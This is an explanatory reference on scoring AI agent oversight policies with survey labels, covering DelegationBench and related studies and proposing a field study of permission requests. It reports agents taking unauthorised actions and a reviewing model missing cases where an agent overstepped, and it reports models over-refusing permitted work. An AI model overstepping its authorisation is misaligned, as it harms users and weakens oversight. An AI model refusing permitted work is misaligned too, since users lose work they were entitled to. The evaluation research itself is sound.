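Some products already set limits that users cannot change. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, but declined some high-risk tasks altogether.

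## Can survey answers be used to score an oversight policy?

Survey answers can help to score an oversight policy, but a single percentage of agreement with them is a poor measure. A policy can score well even if it overlooks the features people care about, and it can lose points for being right where the survey answers are wrong. The percentage also mainly measures agreement with what people prefer, which can differ from what the user's task authorised and from what would prevent harm.

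The usual evaluation of an oversight policy resembles a survey with very few respondents. Researchers write scenarios in which an agent is about to take an action, and several annotators give each one a label, such as "act" or "ask". The majority answer becomes the correct label. The researchers then run the policy, often an AI model that reviews actions, on the same scenarios. If its decisions match 80 of 100 labels, it scores 80%.

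### Preference, authorisation and harm

A correct decision can mean three different things, as these invented cases show.

| Agent's action | Does the user want it done without asking? | Did the task authorise it? | Is it harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the ride the user requested | No, they wanted to see the price first | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes old promotional emails when asked only to suggest deletions | Yes, they would have deleted them anyway | No | Yes |
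| Wipes a shared database as instructed | Yes | Yes | No |

A policy of asking the user before each of these actions would always be right by one standard and wrong by the other two.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured authorisation separately from harm. Each of their 286 tasks came with an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions outside the assignment. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. Of those runs, 36.6% were in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so an evaluation of harm alone would have missed them. Agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task.

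Survey answers are most direct as evidence of preference. People can also judge authorisation if they see the instruction and the relevant rules, and they may then agree closely with one another. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three security experts read a written policy and the evidence of permission in 200 cases, and all three agreed on 186. Harm is harder to judge from a short description than preference or authorisation, because it depends on consequences that the respondent can't see.

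### What DelegationBench tested

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether agreement scores can be trusted. Its 156 scenarios cover files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The possible responses are to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

Of these scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs, and the two versions in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature. Twelve pairs vary each of four features: whether the user requested the action, the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and whether other people will see the result. In one reversibility pair, the agent moves a generated thumbnail to the Trash in one version and deletes it permanently in the other. The other 60 scenarios are checks, such as paraphrases and tasks with a necessary fact missing.

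Three computer-science students labelled every scenario. All three agreed on 79, two agreed on 70, and each gave a different answer on the remaining seven. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.543 for whether the agent should act and 0.437 for the choice among all four responses.

Ten models then judged each scenario five times. On the 149 scenarios that had a majority label, they matched it in 50.6% to 73.4% of judgments. A policy that always asked for permission would have scored 47.7%.

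### A keyword rule that beat eight models

Pochampally also wrote a simple keyword rule. It requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, such as those that signal a missing fact. Otherwise it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. This rule gave the majority answer in 69.1% of scenarios, and only two of the ten models scored higher. But it switched its answer within nine of the 48 pairs, whereas the models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of them. The comparison with the models isn't fair, because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios. Still, the result shows that a policy can score well without responding to most of the features the benchmark varies.

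The annotators' labels barely changed within the pairs either. Both versions had a majority label in 44 of the 48 pairs, and among those the net shift from "act" to another response was three pairs. A rule that gave the same answer to both versions therefore lost few points. The annotators' individual votes changed more, with support for acting falling in 20 of the 48 pairs, though this was still fewer than for any of the models.

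One reason is that many of the scenarios were already risky in their low-stakes versions. The majority would have let the agent act in only 10% of those, so raising the stakes could rarely change the majority's answer. The result is therefore good evidence that agreement scores can't detect an unresponsive policy, but weaker evidence that the rule's answer should have changed in the other 39 pairs. Pairs would be more informative if people were fairly evenly divided on the milder version.

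In the pairs about the user's request, the annotators' majority can conflict with what the user asked for. When the instruction no longer covered the action, every model became less willing to act, by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. In one pair, the user asks the agent to review a calendar for conflicts, and the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 pm. Most annotators would let it, so a model that asks first loses a point for being too cautious, even though it kept to the request.

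### Changing the question, or giving the model the task

Pochampally gave the models 48 of the paired scenarios in five formats: the original menu, the same menu with its options in varying order, a shorter version, a version worded like a policy and an open-ended question. Each model's largest change in how often it chose to act ranged from 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. The policy wording caused the largest change in eight of the ten models. Varying the order of the options brought every model's answers closer to the annotators' votes.

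A fixed permission rule doesn't have this problem, because software applies it the same way each time. But many oversight policies include a model that reviews actions. The score that model receives depends partly on its prompt, so anyone who rewords the prompt should test the model again.

The models also received the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the annotators most, asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of its task runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell much less, from 19.2% to 15.8%.

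Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. The task version didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and each model had to work out its own action. Some models may have found an alternative that needed no approval, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs on the 29 scenarios analysed most closely. A score based on proposed actions is therefore relevant to a separate reviewer that sees each action before it runs, but it doesn't show how often an agent will stop and ask on its own.

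Vague instructions seem to be part of the problem. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules for when to act and when to ask, their balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of case equal weight, was 97% to 100%.

### Pairs that change more than one feature

In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, something else changed too, such as whether the task could succeed. This is confounding, which careless selection of vignettes can also cause. For example, a pair meant to test reversibility might have the agent cancel a subscription. In one version the user can restart it at the same price, and in the other the user can't restart it and loses a prepaid fee. If a policy has the agent ask the user first only in the second version, the reason could be the permanence or the money.

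Removing the 13 faulty pairs widened the gap between the models. In the full set, higher stakes lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting by 42 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 65. In the clean pairs, they lowered the rates by 12 and 100 points. The clean-pair figures are imprecise because only 11 clean pairs remain for the two features together, but the full-set figures could have led a company to choose a reviewer for the wrong reason.

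Jing and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the whole operation the same and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Each operation appears in two permitted and two forbidden contexts, so a policy that always allows or always blocks is right in half the contexts.

### Random and systematic errors in the labels

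Suppose the labels are wrong at random 15% of the time, and a policy is truly right in a share *r* of cases. With only two possible answers, the policy matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

score = 0.85*r* + 0.15(1 − *r*)

If 85% of the survey labels are correct and their errors are unrelated to the policy's errors, a perfect policy would score 85%. A policy that is right 90% of the time would score 0.765 + 0.015 = 78%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 0.68 + 0.03 = 71%. The better policy still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, so researchers need about twice as many scenarios to detect it reliably.

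Systematic errors in survey answers can cause a worse policy to outscore a better one. Suppose an agent should act in all 100 test cases, but annotators label the 15 that mention money "ask". A policy that correctly acts in all 100 scores only 85%. One that asks whenever money comes up and acts otherwise would score 100%, despite being wrong in 15 cases. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

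Majority voting reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If three annotators each make independent errors 15% of the time, the majority is wrong in only about 6% of cases. If all three get the same 15% of cases wrong, the majority is wrong in all of those cases too. Social desirability bias could cause shared errors if annotators choose "ask" because it looks responsible.

Consistency doesn't rule out systematic error either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an AI judge that read 2,160 customer-service conversations twice. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2% of cases. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A simple comparison of whether a change was expected with whether one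 occurred caught all 11.

Researchers can test how much their conclusions depend on the labels by rescoring with another set. Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, had models decide whether to proceed or hold in 106 workplace scenarios. A majority of three independent raters disagreed with the benchmark's labels on 13 of them. Using the raters' labels raised the rate at which models held permitted work from 28.1% to 41.1% and lowered the rate at which they allowed unsafe work from 1.0% to 0.4%. The models looked too cautious with either set of labels.

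Another finding depended heavily on the labels. Under the original labels, models did well on scenarios based on well-known disasters but scored 34.6 points lower on similar ones where the evidence showed that someone had dealt with the risk. The raters' labels differed from the originals in only 13 cases, but that was enough to shrink the gap to about 4 points.

### How high could a score go?

A score of 73% means little unless we know how high a policy could score. If there is a right answer but some labels are wrong, the accuracy of the labels sets a practical limit on the score. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of when speakers finish their turn in phone calls, estimated that its labels were 97.1% accurate and noted that scores much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors.

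Preferences limit a policy's score in a different way, because people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If 60% of users want an agent to act and 40% want it to ask, a single rule can satisfy at most 60% of them. In DelegationBench, the highest possible score is 82%, which a policy would reach by giving the most common of the three students' labels in each case. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched 67% of the individual labels, 15 points below that maximum.

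With so few annotators, the 82% is probably too high. Suppose the public is evenly split between "act" and "ask". In a random sample of three people, the majority will be either two or all three of them, so its share will average 75% across many such samples, instead of 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines a similar bias in ceilings calculated from a few people's labels of emotions. A factorial survey with hundreds of respondents can estimate the split much more accurately.

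Pochampally also compared each annotator with the other two. On the scenarios where those two agreed, the third annotator matched them 74% to 80% of the time. This range is a useful reference point but not a strict ceiling, because each comparison used a different set of scenarios and excluded those on which the two disagreed.

Which ceiling applies depends on why people disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from disagreements that reflect people's own beliefs and experiences. Researchers should try to remove the noise but keep the real disagreements. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) developed *NUTMEG*, a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out unreliable answers while keeping consistent differences between groups. So far, the main evidence that it recovers the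 true labels better than older methods comes from synthetic data.

Some researchers leave out disputed cases. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, reports that its automated judge agreed with people on 96.2% of 210 runs, after excluding six on which its two annotators disagreed. Counting those six as failures would lower the figure only to 93.5%. The choice matters far more in DelegationBench, where Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 83.5% on cases where all three annotators agreed and 62.0% on cases where they split two to one. A company choosing defaults needs to know about the disputed cases, because a default will disappoint many users in them.

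### Which scores to report

Researchers should report agreement separately for each feature and kind of action. The overall scores in DelegationBench ranged from 51% to 73%, but agreement on purchases ranged from 20% to 90%. A company whose agent mostly shops would learn little from the overall score. Each result should appear next to the ceiling for the same cases, since people may agree about deleting files but not about spending money.

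The two kinds of mistake also need separate figures. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the same task that varied in how risky they looked and whether they were permitted. GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky.

A count of blocked actions can overstate how well a reviewer judges requests. In one test by Jing and colleagues, a reviewing model let through none of 80 forbidden requests, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answers. The same model allowed only 10 of 80 permitted requests. Evaluators should count unreadable answers separately, because fixing the format could turn some of those blocks into approvals.

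The best score for matched pairs is the share in which the policy gets both versions right. A policy gets no point for a pair if it makes the same decision twice when people's answer changes, or if it reacts to an irrelevant detail when their answer stays the same. A survey can supply both kinds of pair, provided the researchers first decide whether they are scoring preference or authorisation, since the two standards can require different answers, as they do in the calendar example.

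None of these scores measures how a policy performs in use. Anthropic tested the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the excessive ones, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases include only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

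Overall agreement would be especially misleading here because it can rank a policy with no oversight above Anthropic's reviewer. If one action in 1,000 goes too far, a policy that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time, while the reviewer, with the error rates above, is right 99.6% of the time.

Failures can also show which standard a policy fails to meet. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. To avoid that mistake, the reviewer needs to judge more accurately what the user's words permit, and test cases for this should include the user's actual instructions. Training it to recognise more dangerous commands would do little to help.

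## What study would show whether the answers can be trusted?

The most convincing test would have people answer vignettes and then, over several weeks, approve or refuse matching requests from an agent working on their own files. Researchers would later ask them what they think of those decisions, because people approve some requests without reading them. No published study appears to have done all of this. Yan's simulated day came close, but the decisions had no real consequences and the earlier answers did not configure the assistant. The design below borrows from field studies of smartphone permissions and from a 2026 experiment in which people instructed an AI to choose on their behalf.

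### What smartphone studies can teach

In experience sampling, researchers ask people brief questions during daily life about something that has just happened. *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) used this method to study 157 people on their own phones for six weeks. A research app detected when participants granted or denied another app's request for data and prompted them to explain why. The decisions were real, and participants granted 84% of the requests.

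Participants were not always happy with the access they approved. They said they minded granting 10% of the requests they had just approved. In a survey at the end, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the access their apps already had. The difference doesn't prove that people changed their minds, because the final survey used a different scale, included permissions from before the study and described the data more concretely ("pictures" instead of "storage"). A new study should ask the same question about the same request both times.

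Denials were often provisional too. In 40% of them, participants said they could always grant the permission later, and in 13% they wanted the screen to go away.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent modified phones to 36 people for a week. The phones took occasional screenshots when an app requested sensitive data, and participants reviewed these at the end of the week. The researchers had planned to question participants during the week, but feared that this would draw attention to security and change how people behaved. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed.

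In a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), 131 people were asked in the moment, roughly once a day, about a recent request. They knew that their answers would not change what the phone did. They wanted to deny 60% of the requests.

People therefore refused 16% of requests in the study where the decision was real, and 35% and 60% in the two where it had no effect. Hypothetical bias could explain this gap, but so could differences between the requests. Bonné and colleagues studied requests that people saw while using an app, whereas the other two studies included data that apps collected in the background. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the request the same and randomise whether the answer has consequences.

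The 2017 study also shows why a single agreement rate can be misleading. Just over half the participants denied either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests. For a typical person in this group, the first answer about an app and a type of data matched later answers about the same app and data 93% of the time. For the other participants, it matched only 64% of the time.

### Telling an AI what you want, or showing it

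In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people can pass their preferences to an AI. From February to April 2026, US adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Participants could win money from one randomly selected choice, which either they or an AI had made. The researchers excluded people who wrote uninformative instructions or pasted in text, leaving 267 in the analysis.

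Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's new choices from their 13 earlier ones and 71% from their written instructions. As few as two earlier choices could predict as well as the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. Among people for whom one source worked better than the other, only 56% correctly judged which one it would be, which is not reliably better than chance.

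With no information about the person, the model predicted 65% of choices, so giving it 13 of the person's choices added only nine percentage points. A permission study needs the same kind of baseline. As in the experiment, participants should also not know that researchers will compare the AI's predictions with their later choices, so that they have no reason to repeat themselves just to look consistent.

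Lotteries are much simpler than agent requests because the participant sees every outcome and its probability. Past choices might work less well for an agent if those choices include careless approvals. Researchers could test this with little extra effort by asking participants to write a short instruction about deletions as well as answer the vignettes, then comparing how well the instruction and the vignette answers each predict their decisions.

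### The matched design

The file-deletion vignette from the beginning of this reference would suit such a study. It has three factors (whether anyone can restore the file, whether the user's instructions mentioned deletion, and whether the file is a duplicate), so there are eight versions. Each participant would judge all eight and then use an agent for six weeks to organise their own files. During that time, the agent would make eight planned requests, one for each version.

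The requests have to match the vignettes in three ways. First, they state the same facts in the same sentences. Second, the facts fit the situation. To ensure this, the software looks for a real duplicate when the request mentions one, and participants start each tidy-up with a ready-made instruction that either mentions deletion or doesn't. Third, the requests offer the same four answers as the vignettes: "Yes, and don't ask again", "Yes, this time", "No, this time" and "No, never". The first and last correspond to "allow" and "never", and the middle two to "ask".

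Researchers assign 800 people at random to four groups of 200.

| Group | Survey | Planned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | Before using the agent; answers are only for research | Same wording as the vignettes |
| Configured | Before using the agent; answers set the agent's rules | Same wording as the vignettes |
| Survey last | After the six weeks | Same wording as the vignettes |
| Ordinary prompts | Before using the agent; answers are only for research | The product's usual wording |

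Comparing the first two groups' survey answers shows how much people change their answers when they will have to live with the results. Using real incentives to reduce hypothetical bias relies on the same principle. The agent has not yet done anything at this point, so its behavior cannot have affected the answers. The two groups' later approvals are harder to compare because the configured group will have had a different number of everyday prompts from the other group.

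The survey-last group shows whether answering vignettes changes later decisions, the worry that led Wijesekera and colleagues to drop their questions in 2015. The ordinary-prompts group shows how much decisions depend on stating the facts plainly. If reversibility affects decisions in the first group but not in the ordinary-prompts group, the survey may describe people's preferences well while the product's prompts don't give them the information they need.

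In the configured group, the software has to enforce participants' rules itself rather than leave the decision to a model. Michael and Roesner urge companies to prioritize this kind of fixed enforcement in their agents, and without it participants might not get what the study promised them. For the eight planned requests, however, the software asks everyone, whatever their rules, because otherwise researchers would see decisions only from people who had chosen "ask". Participants know from the start that the agent will sometimes ask anyway.

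### Recording more than the click

For each request, researchers record the decision, how long it took and whether the participant opened the details. They also record corrections, such as telling the agent to archive a file instead of deleting it, and reversals, such as restoring a file or changing a rule. A participant who denies a request should be able to say whether they object to this deletion or to the agent's whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems in general make this distinction.

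That evening, the participant sees the request again, with a plain explanation of its consequences, and answers "Would you want your agent to do this?" Survey answers used to choose defaults are compared with this considered judgment, while those used to forecast approvals are compared with the original decision.

People may defend a decision they have just made, so the evening answers aren't perfect either. Asking too many questions could also make participants unusually careful. Bonné and colleagues asked about no more than five events a day, and participants answered questions about an average of only 30 events in six weeks.

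### Why the risky requests have to be staged

Ordinary use would produce too few risky requests. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a group of 200 people whose agents each took 100 actions would see about 160 irreversible actions, fewer than one per person. Many of those would be routine, such as sending an email the user had just asked for. Choosing requests at random has the same problem. In the 2017 smartphone study, which favoured frequent requests, 55% of the questions concerned nearby Wi-Fi networks and only about 0.5% concerned browser history.

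It would also be wrong to let an agent destroy someone's only copy of a file for research. The planned requests are therefore tests that the software never carries out. All eight have to be tests, because if only the permanent deletions were, participants might learn that these never really happen, and the measured effect of reversibility would be wrong.

Each participant also receives two requests that nobody should approve, such as one to delete the whole folder they have just asked the agent to tidy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test for human reviewers, using clearly wrong proposals that the software blocks before they have any effect. The share of participants who approve the two requests gives a rough estimate of how often people approve requests without reading them.

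Participants who know that some requests are tests may become more alert, or may approve a dangerous request because they assume it isn't real. Researchers can check for this by comparing approval rates for the test requests and for similar everyday deletions that do run. If people approve 80% of the everyday deletions but 95% of the matching tests, they are probably not taking the tests seriously.

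### How many people?

Suppose researchers expect survey answers to match later yes-or-no decisions 75% of the time, and want to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. With independent decisions, they would need

n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 288

Each participant makes several decisions, so the design effect applies here as it did in the booking survey. If each participant misses one of the eight planned requests, seven decisions remain. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is then 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2, and the study needs 288 × 2.2 = 634 decisions, or about 91 people.

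The number of people the study needs depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.4, it would need 140. Researchers can get a first idea of how much people's survey answers cluster from the data-sharing answers that Wu and colleagues collected, which are public according to *PrivacySIM*. But only a pilot can show how much the agreement between answers and decisions clusters.

Ninety-one people would be enough to estimate the agreement rate in one group, but the other estimates require more. With 200 people and the same assumptions, the margin of error is about 3.4 points for agreement, 3.9 points for the gap between the survey's level and the real one, and 4.7 points for the gap between the two effects of reversibility. The last figure is somewhat too low because it is calculated as if this gap were the same for everyone. Paying all 800 participants the $80 each that Bonné and colleagues offered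 for six weeks would cost $64,000.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Researchers should publish their criteria before collecting any data. The criteria should require the whole 95% interval for the difference between answers and decisions to fall within a set limit. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a small study can easily miss a large one. The limits in this table are examples.

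| Use | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Share saying yes in the survey and in considered judgments | Gap of less than 10 points |
| Effect | Change caused by each factor in the survey and in considered judgments | Same direction, and gap of less than 10 points |
| Individual prediction | Accuracy using the person's own answers and using the most common answer | Own answers more accurate by at least 5 points |

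With 200 people, the observed gap in levels must be no more than about 6 points to pass. A company that would change its default over a bias of only 2 points needs a stricter limit and a much larger study. Narrowing the margin from 3.9 to 1.5 points would take about 1,350 people.

For individual prediction, the margin is about 4 points if the two methods disagree on 30% of decisions. An improvement of 9 points, like the one Ellis and Huang found, would be borderline. Researchers should report the result separately for people who gave mixed answers, because people who always say yes or always say no are easy to predict, and including them can hide poor predictions for everyone else.

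A company that wants to forecast approvals should repeat the comparisons using people's original decisions as the standard. If people approve many requests out of habit, the survey might pass one test and fail the other.

### Recalibration when only the effects hold

If the survey correctly measures how each factor affects people's answers but gets the overall level of permission wrong, a company can still use it by measuring the real level for one common, safe action and adjusting the rest. Suppose 60% of respondents would allow a deletion that can be undone, but 80% want it when they consider real cases. The simplest correction adds 20 points to every survey figure. Another converts each figure to odds and multiplies them by 2.67, the ratio of the real odds (80/20 = 4) to the survey odds (60/40 = 1.5).

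| Deletion | Survey | Add 20 points | Multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable duplicate | 60% | 80% (measured) | 80% (measured) |
| Restorable only copy | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Permanent deletion of only copy | 10% | 30% | 23% |

Adding points preserves differences in percentage points, which the criteria above test. But it can give impossible results, since adding 20 points to an action with 90% approval in the survey would give 110%. Multiplying the odds avoids this but assumes that odds ratios, rather than percentage-point differences, carry over from the survey to real use. Researchers should choose the method that fits the validation data better, then check it on an action they did not use for the correction.

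Neither method works if the bias is larger for risky actions than for safe ones. The company therefore needs the staged requests even if it plans to measure only safe actions later. It would also need to repeat the measurement when the product or its users change, because the correction may change too.

Recalibrating levels does not improve predictions about individual users, because adding 20 points to the average does not identify which of them answered too cautiously.

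### Consent, deception and privacy

The consent form should explain that the agent will work on real files, that the software will record decisions and that some requests will be tests. It need not identify the tests or reveal that researchers will compare decisions with survey answers. Both smartphone studies that examined people's reactions to real apps on their own phones without warning them first took a similar approach. Bonné and colleagues and, in 2015, Wijesekera and colleagues recruited participants for general studies of phone or app use and did not mention privacy.

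Telling participants that a deletion is permanent when it will never happen is a greater deception than withholding the purpose of the study. To limit it, researchers should reveal each test the same evening, right after the participant gives a considered judgment, and keep the file in place throughout. An ethics board should review this arrangement, and participants should be able to withdraw their data after the full explanation at the end. The promises about the survey must also be true, so answers given "only for research" must not change anyone's settings.

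File names can reveal an illness or a divorce, and files often contain information about other people. The software can store the three factors and the decision without recording file names or contents. In the 2015 study, screenshots stayed on the phones during the week, and researchers looked at them only with the participant's permission. Bonné and colleagues encrypted the data sent between the phone and the research team, and deleted identifying information after collection.

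Employers should not have access to individual results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring how people review an agent's work is workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data to judge their performance. Employees who expected this would also check requests more carefully than usual, which would bias the measurement.

Even with these protections, some people will refuse to install software that records their decisions. Of the 193 people recruited for the Google study, 34 never finished setting up the app, and two dropped out over concerns about the access it needed. Cautious people may be more likely to leave. Three of the four groups in the proposed study answer the vignettes before installing anything, so researchers can check for this by comparing the answers of those who leave with those of people who stay.
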